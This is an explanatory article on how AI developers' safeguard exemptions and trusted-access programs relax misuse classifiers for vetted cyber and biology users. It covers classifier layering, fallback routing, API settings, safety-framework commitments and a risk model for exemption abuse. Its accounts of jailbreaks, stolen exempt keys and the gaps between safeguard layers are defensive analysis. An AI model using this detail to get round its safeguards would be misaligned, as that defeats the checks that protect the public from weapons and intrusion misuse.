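# Exemptions and trusted-access programs that relax AI misuse safeguards for vetted users

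## What a safeguard exemption is

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI make their models withhold some help with biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because that help could also be used to build a weapon or break into a computer system. A safeguard exemption is a decision to switch off or loosen some of these safeguards for a named person, organisation, account or type of traffic. Outside users mostly get one through a trusted-access program, a standing scheme they join by application or invitation. Both companies ran several such programs in 2026 and changed the rules more than once, so the rules that applied depend on the date.

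Exemptions are needed because a model can't always tell from a request whether the user has a legitimate purpose. Suppose a company hires a security tester to look for weaknesses in its systems by attacking them. The tester finds a server running software with a known flaw and asks a model for a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. The tester has a good reason to ask, because a client can ignore a flaw on a list more easily than a demonstrated break-in. But an extortionist who found the same server could send the same request. The difference is that the tester has a contract with the company, which the model can't confirm from the text because the extortionist could also claim to have the owner's permission.

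OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even plainer example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may precede a patch or an attack. OpenAI later defined cyber abuse to include dual-use activity when the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds the authorisation granted. All three conditions depend on facts about the user and the user's dealings with the system's owner, which a model that reads only the request has no access to.

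Dual-use work has methods or results that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and it is common in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on snake-venom components that make human blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic adds that capable wrongdoers know about this ambiguity and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

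### The safeguards in question

Developers rely on three kinds of protection, which act at different times. The earliest is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials.

A misuse classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags those that could help cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built its first large set of these classifiers, aimed at biological weapons. Staff wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but relevant to biological attacks. They generated artificial conversations in each category and trained language models on them to tell the categories apart. These classifiers run while the user waits.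 When one flags something, the user may get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. For example, Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June 2026, passed flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Developers can also review stored conversations later. Because nobody is waiting for the result, they can use slower and more accurate systems, but the answer has already been sent by then. This review is possible only if the developer keeps the conversations. With Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class.

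An exemption rarely relaxes all of these safeguards. In the 2025 document, Anthropic offered vetted customers "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions", kept monitoring them, and reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on if it saw misuse or work outside the agreed scope. Exemptions are also limited by subject. Under its rules as of 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosened only cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester who asked about virology was subject to the same biology classifiers as anyone else.

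The effect of an exemption depends on whether the developer relaxes the system-level guardrails or the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on advanced requests such as building chains of exploits or bypassing authentication. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard on and 2.0% with the system-level guardrails off, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. These are OpenAI's own figures for advanced security work, and we can infer little from them about routine jobs like analysing malware. The difference between the layers is why some exemptions come as a separate, more permissive model and others as a setting on the request.

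### Who pays for a strict classifier

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests (false positives) and miss harmful ones (false negatives). Some false negatives occur without anyone trying to evade the classifier, while others result from jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that bypass a model's safeguards without the developer's consent.

Developers can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other, and Anthropic does so on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It widened the margin further that June, after Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model into identifying software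 vulnerabilities and, in one case, producing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that measured this trade-off. Staff retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks and tested it on later attacks from the same body of testing. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

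Ordinary users barely notice errors like these. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But that average includes people drafting emails and fixing spreadsheets, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards affect a virologist, whose questions are nearly all about viruses. In the 2025 report, the classifiers Anthropic was about to deploy blocked 72.3% of the items in the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of virology questions whose makers had left out some clearly hazardous material. Anthropic presented this as evidence of good coverage, but blocking that many questions would also heavily obstruct a working virologist.

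A more precise classifier would solve this only for some people. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. This helped clinicians and people asking about lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work. The classifier correctly recognises their requests as dual-use, but no amount of tuning on the text can establish that they have a good reason to ask.

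OpenAI has faced the same complaint, and the help page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts that standard safeguards can create high friction for researchers doing beneficial work. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum by a subscriber of about three years, described blocks on genomics, teaching and laboratory planning. This is one user's account and doesn't show how common the problem is. Security firms had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April 2026 that some of OpenAI's partners had had dual-use queries refused. It described the company as moving away from restricting what models can do and towards checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

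Developers usually know little about who is using their models. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it suspended both models for everyone. Vetting fills part of this gap for a small set of users by checking who they are, whom they work for, what they plan to do and how well they protect their access. These checks provide evidence of intent but can't prove it. An employee of a reputable firm can exceed the client's permission, and a thief can steal the employee's login. Developers therefore add other compensating controls (secure access, logging, monitoring and incident response) to replace some of the protection that the classifier gave.

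### Who receives exemptions

Security professionals are the most visible group, ranging from penetration-testing firms to individuals who hunt for bugs for rewards. Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave invited cyberdefenders and makers of critical software access to a model the company considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications from security teams and, at the lowest of three access tiers, from individuals. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attack testing and exploit development.

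Life scientists have separate schemes. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its mainline models for legitimate biology. OpenAI's special access program offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, to select enterprise customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends trusted access to people who prepare for biological threats.

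Anthropic's cyber program has a route for government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed government partners, vetted researchers and corporate partners among those OpenAI gives "unrestricted access". That wording goes too far, at least for the current program, because OpenAI states that Daybreak does not remove all safeguards or all refusals.

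Outside evaluators need to see a model's answers with the safeguards off to measure what it could do if misused, and they have to attack a safeguard to test it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tested successive versions of the company's classifiers and found a range of vulnerabilities.

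The remaining group is developers' own staff and the contractors who work with them, who do not apply through the public forms. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and reported them to Google. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Anthropic announced that result on the day it launched the model, when its biology program for outside researchers was still a plan.

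### Early access and stolen weights

A safeguard exemption is different from early access, where a customer gets a model before the public does but the safeguards may be fully on. Project Glasswing at first combined the two, giving its members a model nobody else could use and fewer restrictions on it. From June 2026 the exemption no longer depended on having a model the public lacked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, available to the public with safeguards and to a few partners with some of them lifted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the versions of November 2026 follow the same pattern. Users can also have access without an exemption. Under Daybreak's rules in late 2026, a Blue user could have access to OpenAI's Astra model with standard safeguards still in place.

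Theft of model weights is a different danger from abuse of an exemption. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and Anthropic warned in May 2025 that anyone who stole them could run the model with no deployment protections. But an exempt user sends requests to a service that the developer still controls, so the developer can read the logs and restore the classifiers. Anthropic guards against theft by limiting how fast data can leave its secure systems and requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. It relies on vetting and monitoring to guard against abuse of exemptions.

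Using an exempt customer's stolen password counts as abuse of an exemption, even though it also involves theft. Anthropic groups criminals who win approval as trusted customers with those who steal such a customer's access key, and treats theft of the model weights as a separate threat. In 2025 it judged both threats unlikely and paid outside firms to watch for leaked keys, particularly from exempt organisations. At the time, it vetted these users by hand and its models were much weaker. It has since opened its programs to a wider public, including individuals.

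How much risk an exemption adds therefore depends on who gets access and for which tasks, who decides, what checks follow, and whether a developer's own staff face the same checks as customers.

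## How a safeguard is relaxed for one user

A penetration tester who wants a working exploit for a client's server will often send the request through the developer's API, the interface that customers' software uses to call a model. Several checks apply before the tester receives an answer, and an exemption changes only one or two of them.

### The path of a request

The developer's systems check the account before they consider the wording of a request. The API key sent with the request belongs to one organisation and one project within it, and the developer keeps a record of the models and exemptions that project may use. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, naming a specialised model in a request doesn't give access to it unless the organisation and project have approval.

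Next, a misuse classifier checks the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, lists four subjects that the company's classifiers cover: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning. A fifth category covers other breaches of the usage policy. An exploit request would most likely trigger the cyber classifier. Under the tester's exemption, the developer usually loosens or skips that classifier for the tester's account but keeps the biology classifier running.

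The model may still refuse a request that the classifier lets through, because loosening a classifier doesn't change the model's training. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the public Fable 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two of the company's general-purpose models. Users can easily confuse a model's refusal with a classifier's block because Anthropic's API labels both "refusal". The customer has to check the category field to see which classifier fired.

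A classifier also checks the answer while the model is writing it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, these classifiers have been able to stop an answer partway through since the Claude 4 generation, and Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial answer. This check can catch a request that sounds innocent but leads to a dangerous answer. If an exemption covers only the input, the output check could still cut the answer off and leave the tester with an incomplete exploit.

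Finally, the developer stores the exchange and may review it later, alongside the account's other traffic. Past traffic can also affect new requests. For example, OpenAI runs extra checks on some cyber and biology requests, depending on the request and the account's recent activity. An exemption normally leaves storage and review in place.

Customers are responsible for some of the safeguards. A model working as an agent can run commands as well as write text, and OpenAI points out that trusted access doesn't set up the customer's tools or define the scope of an engagement. OpenAI advises customers to check each sensitive action against the approved scope before the agent carries it out, and to stop the agent if the action can't be checked.

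### Three designs

The simplest way to build an exemption is to keep one model for everybody and adjust the classifiers around it. OpenAI did this with *Daybreak Blue*, an alias for the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards calibrated for defensive security work. In September 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards. This approach lets the developer maintain only one model and turn the exemption on or off for a single request. But the model's own refusals remain, and they hinder the most advanced security work more than the classifiers do.

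Mistakes in this design are hard to see because the model has the same name whether the exemption is on or off. If the setting is too strict, the tester gets refusals and can't tell whether the setting or a limit that applies to everyone caused them. If it is too loose, unvetted people get answers that look ordinary, as could happen when a setting disabled Anthropic's classifiers for contractors.

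Anthropic uses separate names, Fable and Mythos, for models with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two June 2026 versions with the same capabilities, price and context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), but separate model IDs. Only Fable 5 had safety classifiers that could decline requests. By September the difference was smaller. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards, and participants in its life-sciences program got safeguards designed for professional research while all other safeguards stayed on.

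Separate names make auditing easier, since each response includes the name of the model that produced it. A tester who calls Fable by accident can find the mistake in the log. But an error in the account check is dangerous, because a customer wrongly given access to Mythos 5 in June would have bypassed all of those classifiers at once, including any for subjects unrelated to the customer's work.

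OpenAI has also trained models to refuse less. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that is less likely to refuse legitimate security work. It also added abilities such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is a custom version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SiliconANGLE. It completed nearly all the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security work, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

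OpenAI held that permissive models need more restrictive deployment, and its test results show why. Relaxing the guardrails on GPT-5.6 Sol by mistake would have unlocked very little of that work, because the model itself still refused. The same mistake with GPT-5.6-Cyber would leave monitoring and later review as the main protection. Turning the guardrails back on could block requests again, but it couldn't restore the refusals that training had removed from GPT-5.6-Cyber.

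A specialised model also has to be replaced with each generation. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and customers who still use it must move to a newer cyber model before then.

Developers can combine these designs. In mid-2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with "more precise safeguards" for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attack testing. Daybreak Red now both loosens the safeguards on general models and gives access to the specialised ones.

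### OpenAI's approval, setting and request field

Under Daybreak, OpenAI approves an organisation for Blue, Red or both. Approval alone doesn't relax any safeguards, because the controls are off by default and an administrator has to turn them on.

In the API, only an owner of the organisation, not a project owner, can enable a tier for a particular project. Nobody can enable Daybreak on an organisation's default project, which makes it harder to accidentally relax safeguards for traffic not assigned to another project. For staff who sign in through ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells the workspace owner to leave Daybreak off for the whole workspace and switch it on for a chosen role. A change takes up to about 15 minutes to reach an API project and about 10 to reach a workspace, so a test run immediately afterwards may still reflect the old setting.

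The user then chooses which safeguards apply to each request. In the API, the user sets the field `access_programs.cyber` to `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the choice is a toggle that is off by default. The API field doesn't select a model, so a tester who wants GPT-5.6-Cyber must name that model and also set the field to `daybreak_red`. The tester can switch back to `standard` for routine programming in the same project.

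This arrangement is recent. Under the August 2026 rules, OpenAI's customers chose their access through the model name, using either an alias such as `gpt-daybreak-blue` or the underlying model's ID. Even after OpenAI added the field, a request that omitted it got the highest tier available. OpenAI reversed that default with GPT-6.1 Terra, which applies standard safeguards when the field is omitted. The new default is safer because forgetting the field now causes a refusal that the tester will notice and can fix, whereas before it could loosen the safeguards without anyone noticing.

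The effect of each tier also depends on the model. These were OpenAI's rules at about 30 November 2026:

| Model | Daybreak off or not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier general models; GPT-6 Luna; GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the workspace or API organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
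| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing approved customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

OpenAI's help pages don't explain why the newest general models keep standard safeguards under Blue. OpenAI probably wants stronger evidence about users before it relaxes safeguards on a stronger model. It argued in April that risk depends on the user, the signs that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model. Blue is also easier to get than Red, since individuals can apply for it, while Red is for organisations and requires stronger verification and access controls.

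The exception for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra fits this explanation. An employee with Blue gets reduced refusals on Astra only if the employer has passed the review for Red, so the result depends on how thoroughly OpenAI has checked the organisation. Timing seems to matter too. About eleven days earlier, the published rules had no such exception, and OpenAI said it was working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers. OpenAI may therefore offer reduced refusals on new models to Red customers first and to Blue customers later.

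A customer with Blue alone can lose the exemption by upgrading. A tester who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to standard safeguards even though the approval hasn't changed. The tester may not notice at first, since an ordinary answer doesn't show whether Daybreak is on. OpenAI suggests checking directly by asking for a local demonstration of an exploit for a particular published flaw. A refusal doesn't necessarily mean Daybreak is off, because some safeguards remain after approval.

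### Rerouting to a weaker model

A developer can send a flagged request to a less capable model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. According to Axios, the substitute, Opus 4.8, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This method still gives innocent users an answer while giving malicious users less help. OpenAI used it in Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's blog post from April, describes how Codex sends flagged requests to the older GPT-5.2, notifies the user, and logs the substitute's name.

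Anthropic's API reroutes a refused request to another model only if the customer asks for it; otherwise, the customer gets the refusal. The customer can use Anthropic's default routing, which picks a substitute based on the subject that triggered the classifier, or name up to three substitutes in order. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted substitutes for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Some categories, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, have no recommended substitute, so under default routing the refusal stands.

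Rerouting is a nuisance for researchers, because a result published under one model's name may come partly from another. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, four points ahead of second-placed Opus 4.8. But that score was for Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", so Opus 4.8 may have produced some of the answers credited to Fable 5.

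Anthropic's benchmark results give an idea of how much safeguards can affect scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. Anthropic tested Fable with its normal safeguards on. When those safeguards were triggered, Opus 4.8 generally completed the cyber tasks and Opus 5 the biology tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic scored such tasks as zero. Readers comparing published scores therefore need to know how each tester treated blocked tasks.

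Repeating an experiment is harder still. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model and may change it, so a later run could use a different substitute. After a conversation falls back, the API usually sends its later turns straight to the substitute for about an hour. When a classifier stops an answer, the substitute continues from the partial text if the customer was receiving the answer as the model wrote it, but starts over if the customer asked for the whole answer at once.

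Researchers can limit the damage by naming a fixed substitute model and recording which model answered each item. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software lets them name the substitute. If they don't, it records the refusal and the category that triggered it, where there is one. Without that record, a script that looks only for errors could score a block as a wrong answer, because Anthropic's API returns a blocked request as a successful response, sometimes with no text. An exemption would spare a researcher many of these blocks, but colleagues without one couldn't repeat the experiment under the same conditions.

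### Separate switches for blocking and logging

When a developer stops blocking a user's requests, its records of what the user does become more important. If one switch controlled both blocking and recording, the tester's exemption would remove the block on exploit code and also the record of what the tester did with it. This would be worse if the exemption was a mistake, because the developer would lack the records that could reveal the mistake.

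OpenAI and Anthropic both treat data retention separately from safeguards. Turning on Daybreak doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps data, and a customer who wants zero data retention must request it separately for the particular organisation and API endpoint. In June 2026 Anthropic applied its 30-day retention rule to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although only Fable had the classifiers. In September it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, but Fable's classifiers still blocked or rerouted their requests.

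When the controls are separate, a developer can also tighten one as it loosens the other. OpenAI does this for customers of its most capable cyber models. Where it can store the traffic, it monitors for suspicious activity and may suspend access if that activity passes a threshold. For customers with zero data retention, it does the same and also blocks individual suspicious requests, since it can't read them later. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit such "no-visibility" use of its permissive models, especially through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of the request.

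## What developers' safety frameworks require of exemptions

When a developer relaxes a classifier for a user, it has to decide how strong the replacement safeguard must be. That decision belongs in its safety framework, the published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and every main version since 2023 has covered exemptions. In October 2024, Anthropic committed to showing that the replacement gave as much assurance as the safeguard it had relaxed, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026.

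### Anthropic's clause on trusted users, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It reserves ASL-3 for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In the first version of the policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) allowed "tiered access" to such models for a select group of vetted users. These users needed a beneficial purpose that depended on the dangerous capability, and Anthropic could grant access only "safely and with sufficient oversight". Its example was cancer researchers at organisations with strong security and internal controls. For the weaker models of the time, Anthropic would consider switching off misuse detection only case by case, for extremely low-risk uses that actively involved its own personnel.

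Anthropic didn't explain how much oversight was sufficient. The exemption in the 2023 version was also hard to reconcile with that version's testing rule, which required experts to attack each ASL-3 deployment and fail to extract seriously dangerous help. A deployment built for the cancer researchers would probably not pass this test, because it is meant to give some of the answers that the experts must not get.

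Anthropic (2024) removed this conflict in version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, by limiting the testing rule to "generally accessible systems" and writing a separate criterion for trusted users. The new criterion required Anthropic to define when it might share a model with reduced safeguards and to "demonstrate that an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic suggested user vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response as possible controls. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, has the same wording.

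The trusted-user criterion was one of seven in the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, and Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that it met the standard. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard, and the policy didn't define "equivalent". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025) criticised the ASL-3 measures as high-level outcomes without actionable, measurable protocols. That criticism fits the trusted-user criterion, since Anthropic named the result it wanted but no way to measure it.

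In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Deployment Standard only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation, and was only considering tiered access controls for it. The policy therefore never required equivalent assurance for a cyber exemption, and Anthropic had removed the requirement entirely by the time it started Project Glasswing in April 2026.

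### How Anthropic judged exemption abuse in May 2025

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, as a precaution, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards report described seven ways someone might get sustained help with a weapon. Anthropic was most worried about a publicly known universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a dangerous subject. The fourth was abuse of an exemption, by an impostor or with a stolen key.

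Anthropic judged this route unlikely because it vetted trusted users, set security requirements for them, monitored how they used the model and watched for leaked keys. In its wider threat model, it also assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give reviewers time to notice a strange pattern in an exempt account. But it wasn't certain, and conceded that a novice might quickly get a useful plan and then carry it out without the model.

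Anthropic also saw exemptions as a way to reduce jailbreaking. Scientists whose work the classifiers block can apply for an exemption, so they have less reason to look for jailbreaks. With fewer people looking, there should be fewer jailbreaks for criminals to copy.

There is much less published evidence on vetting than on classifiers. Anthropic ran a public contest in which people tried to get answers to eight chemical-weapons questions past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, and each of those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic expected that effective public jailbreaks would be available for no more than one day in every five to ten. It published no such figures for vetting. A comparable test of vetting would submit applications with false credentials, count how many win approval, and measure how long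 an exempt account can ask about weapons before someone intervenes.

To address the equivalence requirement, Anthropic cited two sentences about its manual vetting of users with legitimate business needs. It gave more detail in the companion report on activating ASL-3, where it said it checked that an organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy in the past, and that it dealt only with organisations it already had a relationship with. Anthropic concluded that this met the goal of establishing criteria for trusted users, but the policy also required equivalence. Anthropic did not publicly argue that it met that requirement, although it redacted the public safeguards report and the internal version has more detail.

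Equivalence would have been hard to show, because the safeguards depended so heavily on the classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that many public jailbreaks could defeat the trained refusals of most models without such classifiers. Someone who stole an exempt customer's key might therefore need only a public jailbreak, and would probably get better answers than someone who had to get past the classifiers. In the contest, successful jailbreaks scored about 4.8 on average across the eight questions, while a model that answered without refusing scored about 7.0. Part of that gap arose because contestants moved on once they had a passing answer.

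Anthropic could defend its brief treatment of exemptions by arguing that the overall standard required it to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It considered exemption abuse less likely than jailbreaks. It acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly.

For trusted users, Anthropic had promised more specifically that the controls would be equivalent to the classifier they replaced. Meeting the general standard of a significant obstacle wouldn't have shown this, because an obstacle can be significant and still be weaker than the classifier.

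Monitoring for leaked keys can reveal a theft, but it would not detect an impostor who was approved and given a valid key. Only monitoring what exempt customers do with the model could catch that person.

### What survived the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, and dropped the ASL-3 list of criteria. It had come to think fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future models. It also argued that a developer acting alone can't keep the industry's total risk low. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists access controls among the protections that Anthropic kept.

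In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections, which include access controls for trusted users exempted from the classifiers. This version does not require Anthropic to show that those controls match the protection they replace.

Anthropic now compares its protections with its own past practice. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, it promises to keep them at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026, but it does not guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. If the number of exempt users grows, more malicious applicants will get through even when vetting stays just as strict. Equivalence may therefore be lost, although Anthropic approved its 2025 controls under the old criterion and has promised not to weaken them.

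In version 3.4, Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its products won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons. Exempt customers use those products, so the argument has to cover them. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its safeguards, how well they work and any noteworthy changes. If Anthropic made biology exemptions much easier to get, the change would belong in that report.

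The trusted-user commitment still does not cover cyber exemptions. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, and only the automated research threshold includes a recommendation about malicious employees. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it assesses cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

### OpenAI's framework and California's law

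When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's AI transparency bill, it noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own, but similar frameworks can still treat exemptions differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives only illustrative examples of safeguards against malicious users. OpenAI can therefore choose which of them a less restricted model needs, which gives it more freedom than Anthropic had under its 2024 criterion. OpenAI sets the detailed conditions for Daybreak customers in its program rules, which it can change quickly and changed several times in 2026.

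SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As Anthropic describes it, the law requires frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but lets them choose their safety measures with some flexibility. Developers that break the commitments in their frameworks face monetary penalties. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so its promise to maintain access controls for exempt users may carry more legal weight in the Frontier Compliance Framework.

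The law's incident rules may also miss much exemption abuse. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring

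Under this definition, if a thief used an exempt customer's key for weapons research without accessing the model weights, the misuse would count as a critical safety incident only after it led to catastrophic harm.

### Equivalent assurance in numbers

To illustrate what equivalence would involve, suppose 10,000 people apply for an exemption and 20 of them are malicious. If vetting rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the others, 4 malicious and 8,982 legitimate users receive exemptions.

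Let *h* be the expected harm from one malicious user while all the safeguards are on, and suppose an exemption multiplies it by *k*. Before the program, the expected harm from the 20 malicious applicants is 20*h*. Afterwards, the 16 whom the developer rejected still account for 16*h*, since they can use the public model, and the 4 with exemptions account for 4*kh*. Total expected harm therefore rises by 4(*k* − 1)*h*. If *k* is 10, the total nearly triples, from 20*h* to 56*h*.

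Under a strict reading of equivalence, the exemption must add no harm, so *k* can't exceed 1 unless vetting is perfect. Even vetting that rejected 95% of the malicious applicants would let one through, and with *k* at 10 that person would add 9*h*.

A developer might prefer to compare averages. The average applicant behind full safeguards accounts for 0.002*h* of harm, and the average exempt user accounts for the same amount when *k* is about 4.5. The developer could then claim that its exempt users were no more dangerous than its applicants had been, even though total harm had risen from 20*h* to about 34*h*. The result also depends on the comparison group. If one in 10,000 ordinary users is malicious, the exempt group contains a larger share of malicious people even after vetting, and *k* would have to fall to about 0.22 for the averages to match.

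Monitoring works on *k*. Suppose an exemption without monitoring would multiply harm by 10, and reviewers stop some malicious users before they get any useful help:

| Malicious exempt users stopped in time | *k* | Change in total expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +36*h* |
| 50% | 5 | +16*h* |
| 80% | 2 | +4*h* |
| 90% | 1 | None |
| 95% | 0.5 | −2*h* |

Monitoring has to improve as the unlocked capability becomes more dangerous. If the exemption would multiply harm by 100, reviewers must stop 99% of malicious users to break even. They also need enough time to act. Anthropic assumes that a weapon-maker needs weeks of help, which makes early detection plausible in biology, but an attacker can use a working exploit as soon as the model has written it. Reviewing logs the next day would then do little to lower *k*.

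Stolen keys increase the added harm, because every legitimate customer has a key that can be stolen. If criminals take over one in a thousand of the 8,982 legitimate accounts, that adds about nine malicious users to the four who got through vetting. With *k* at 10, the added harm rises from 36*h* to 117*h*. Even perfect vetting would leave most of this risk, so the security of customers' accounts may matter more than the vetting.

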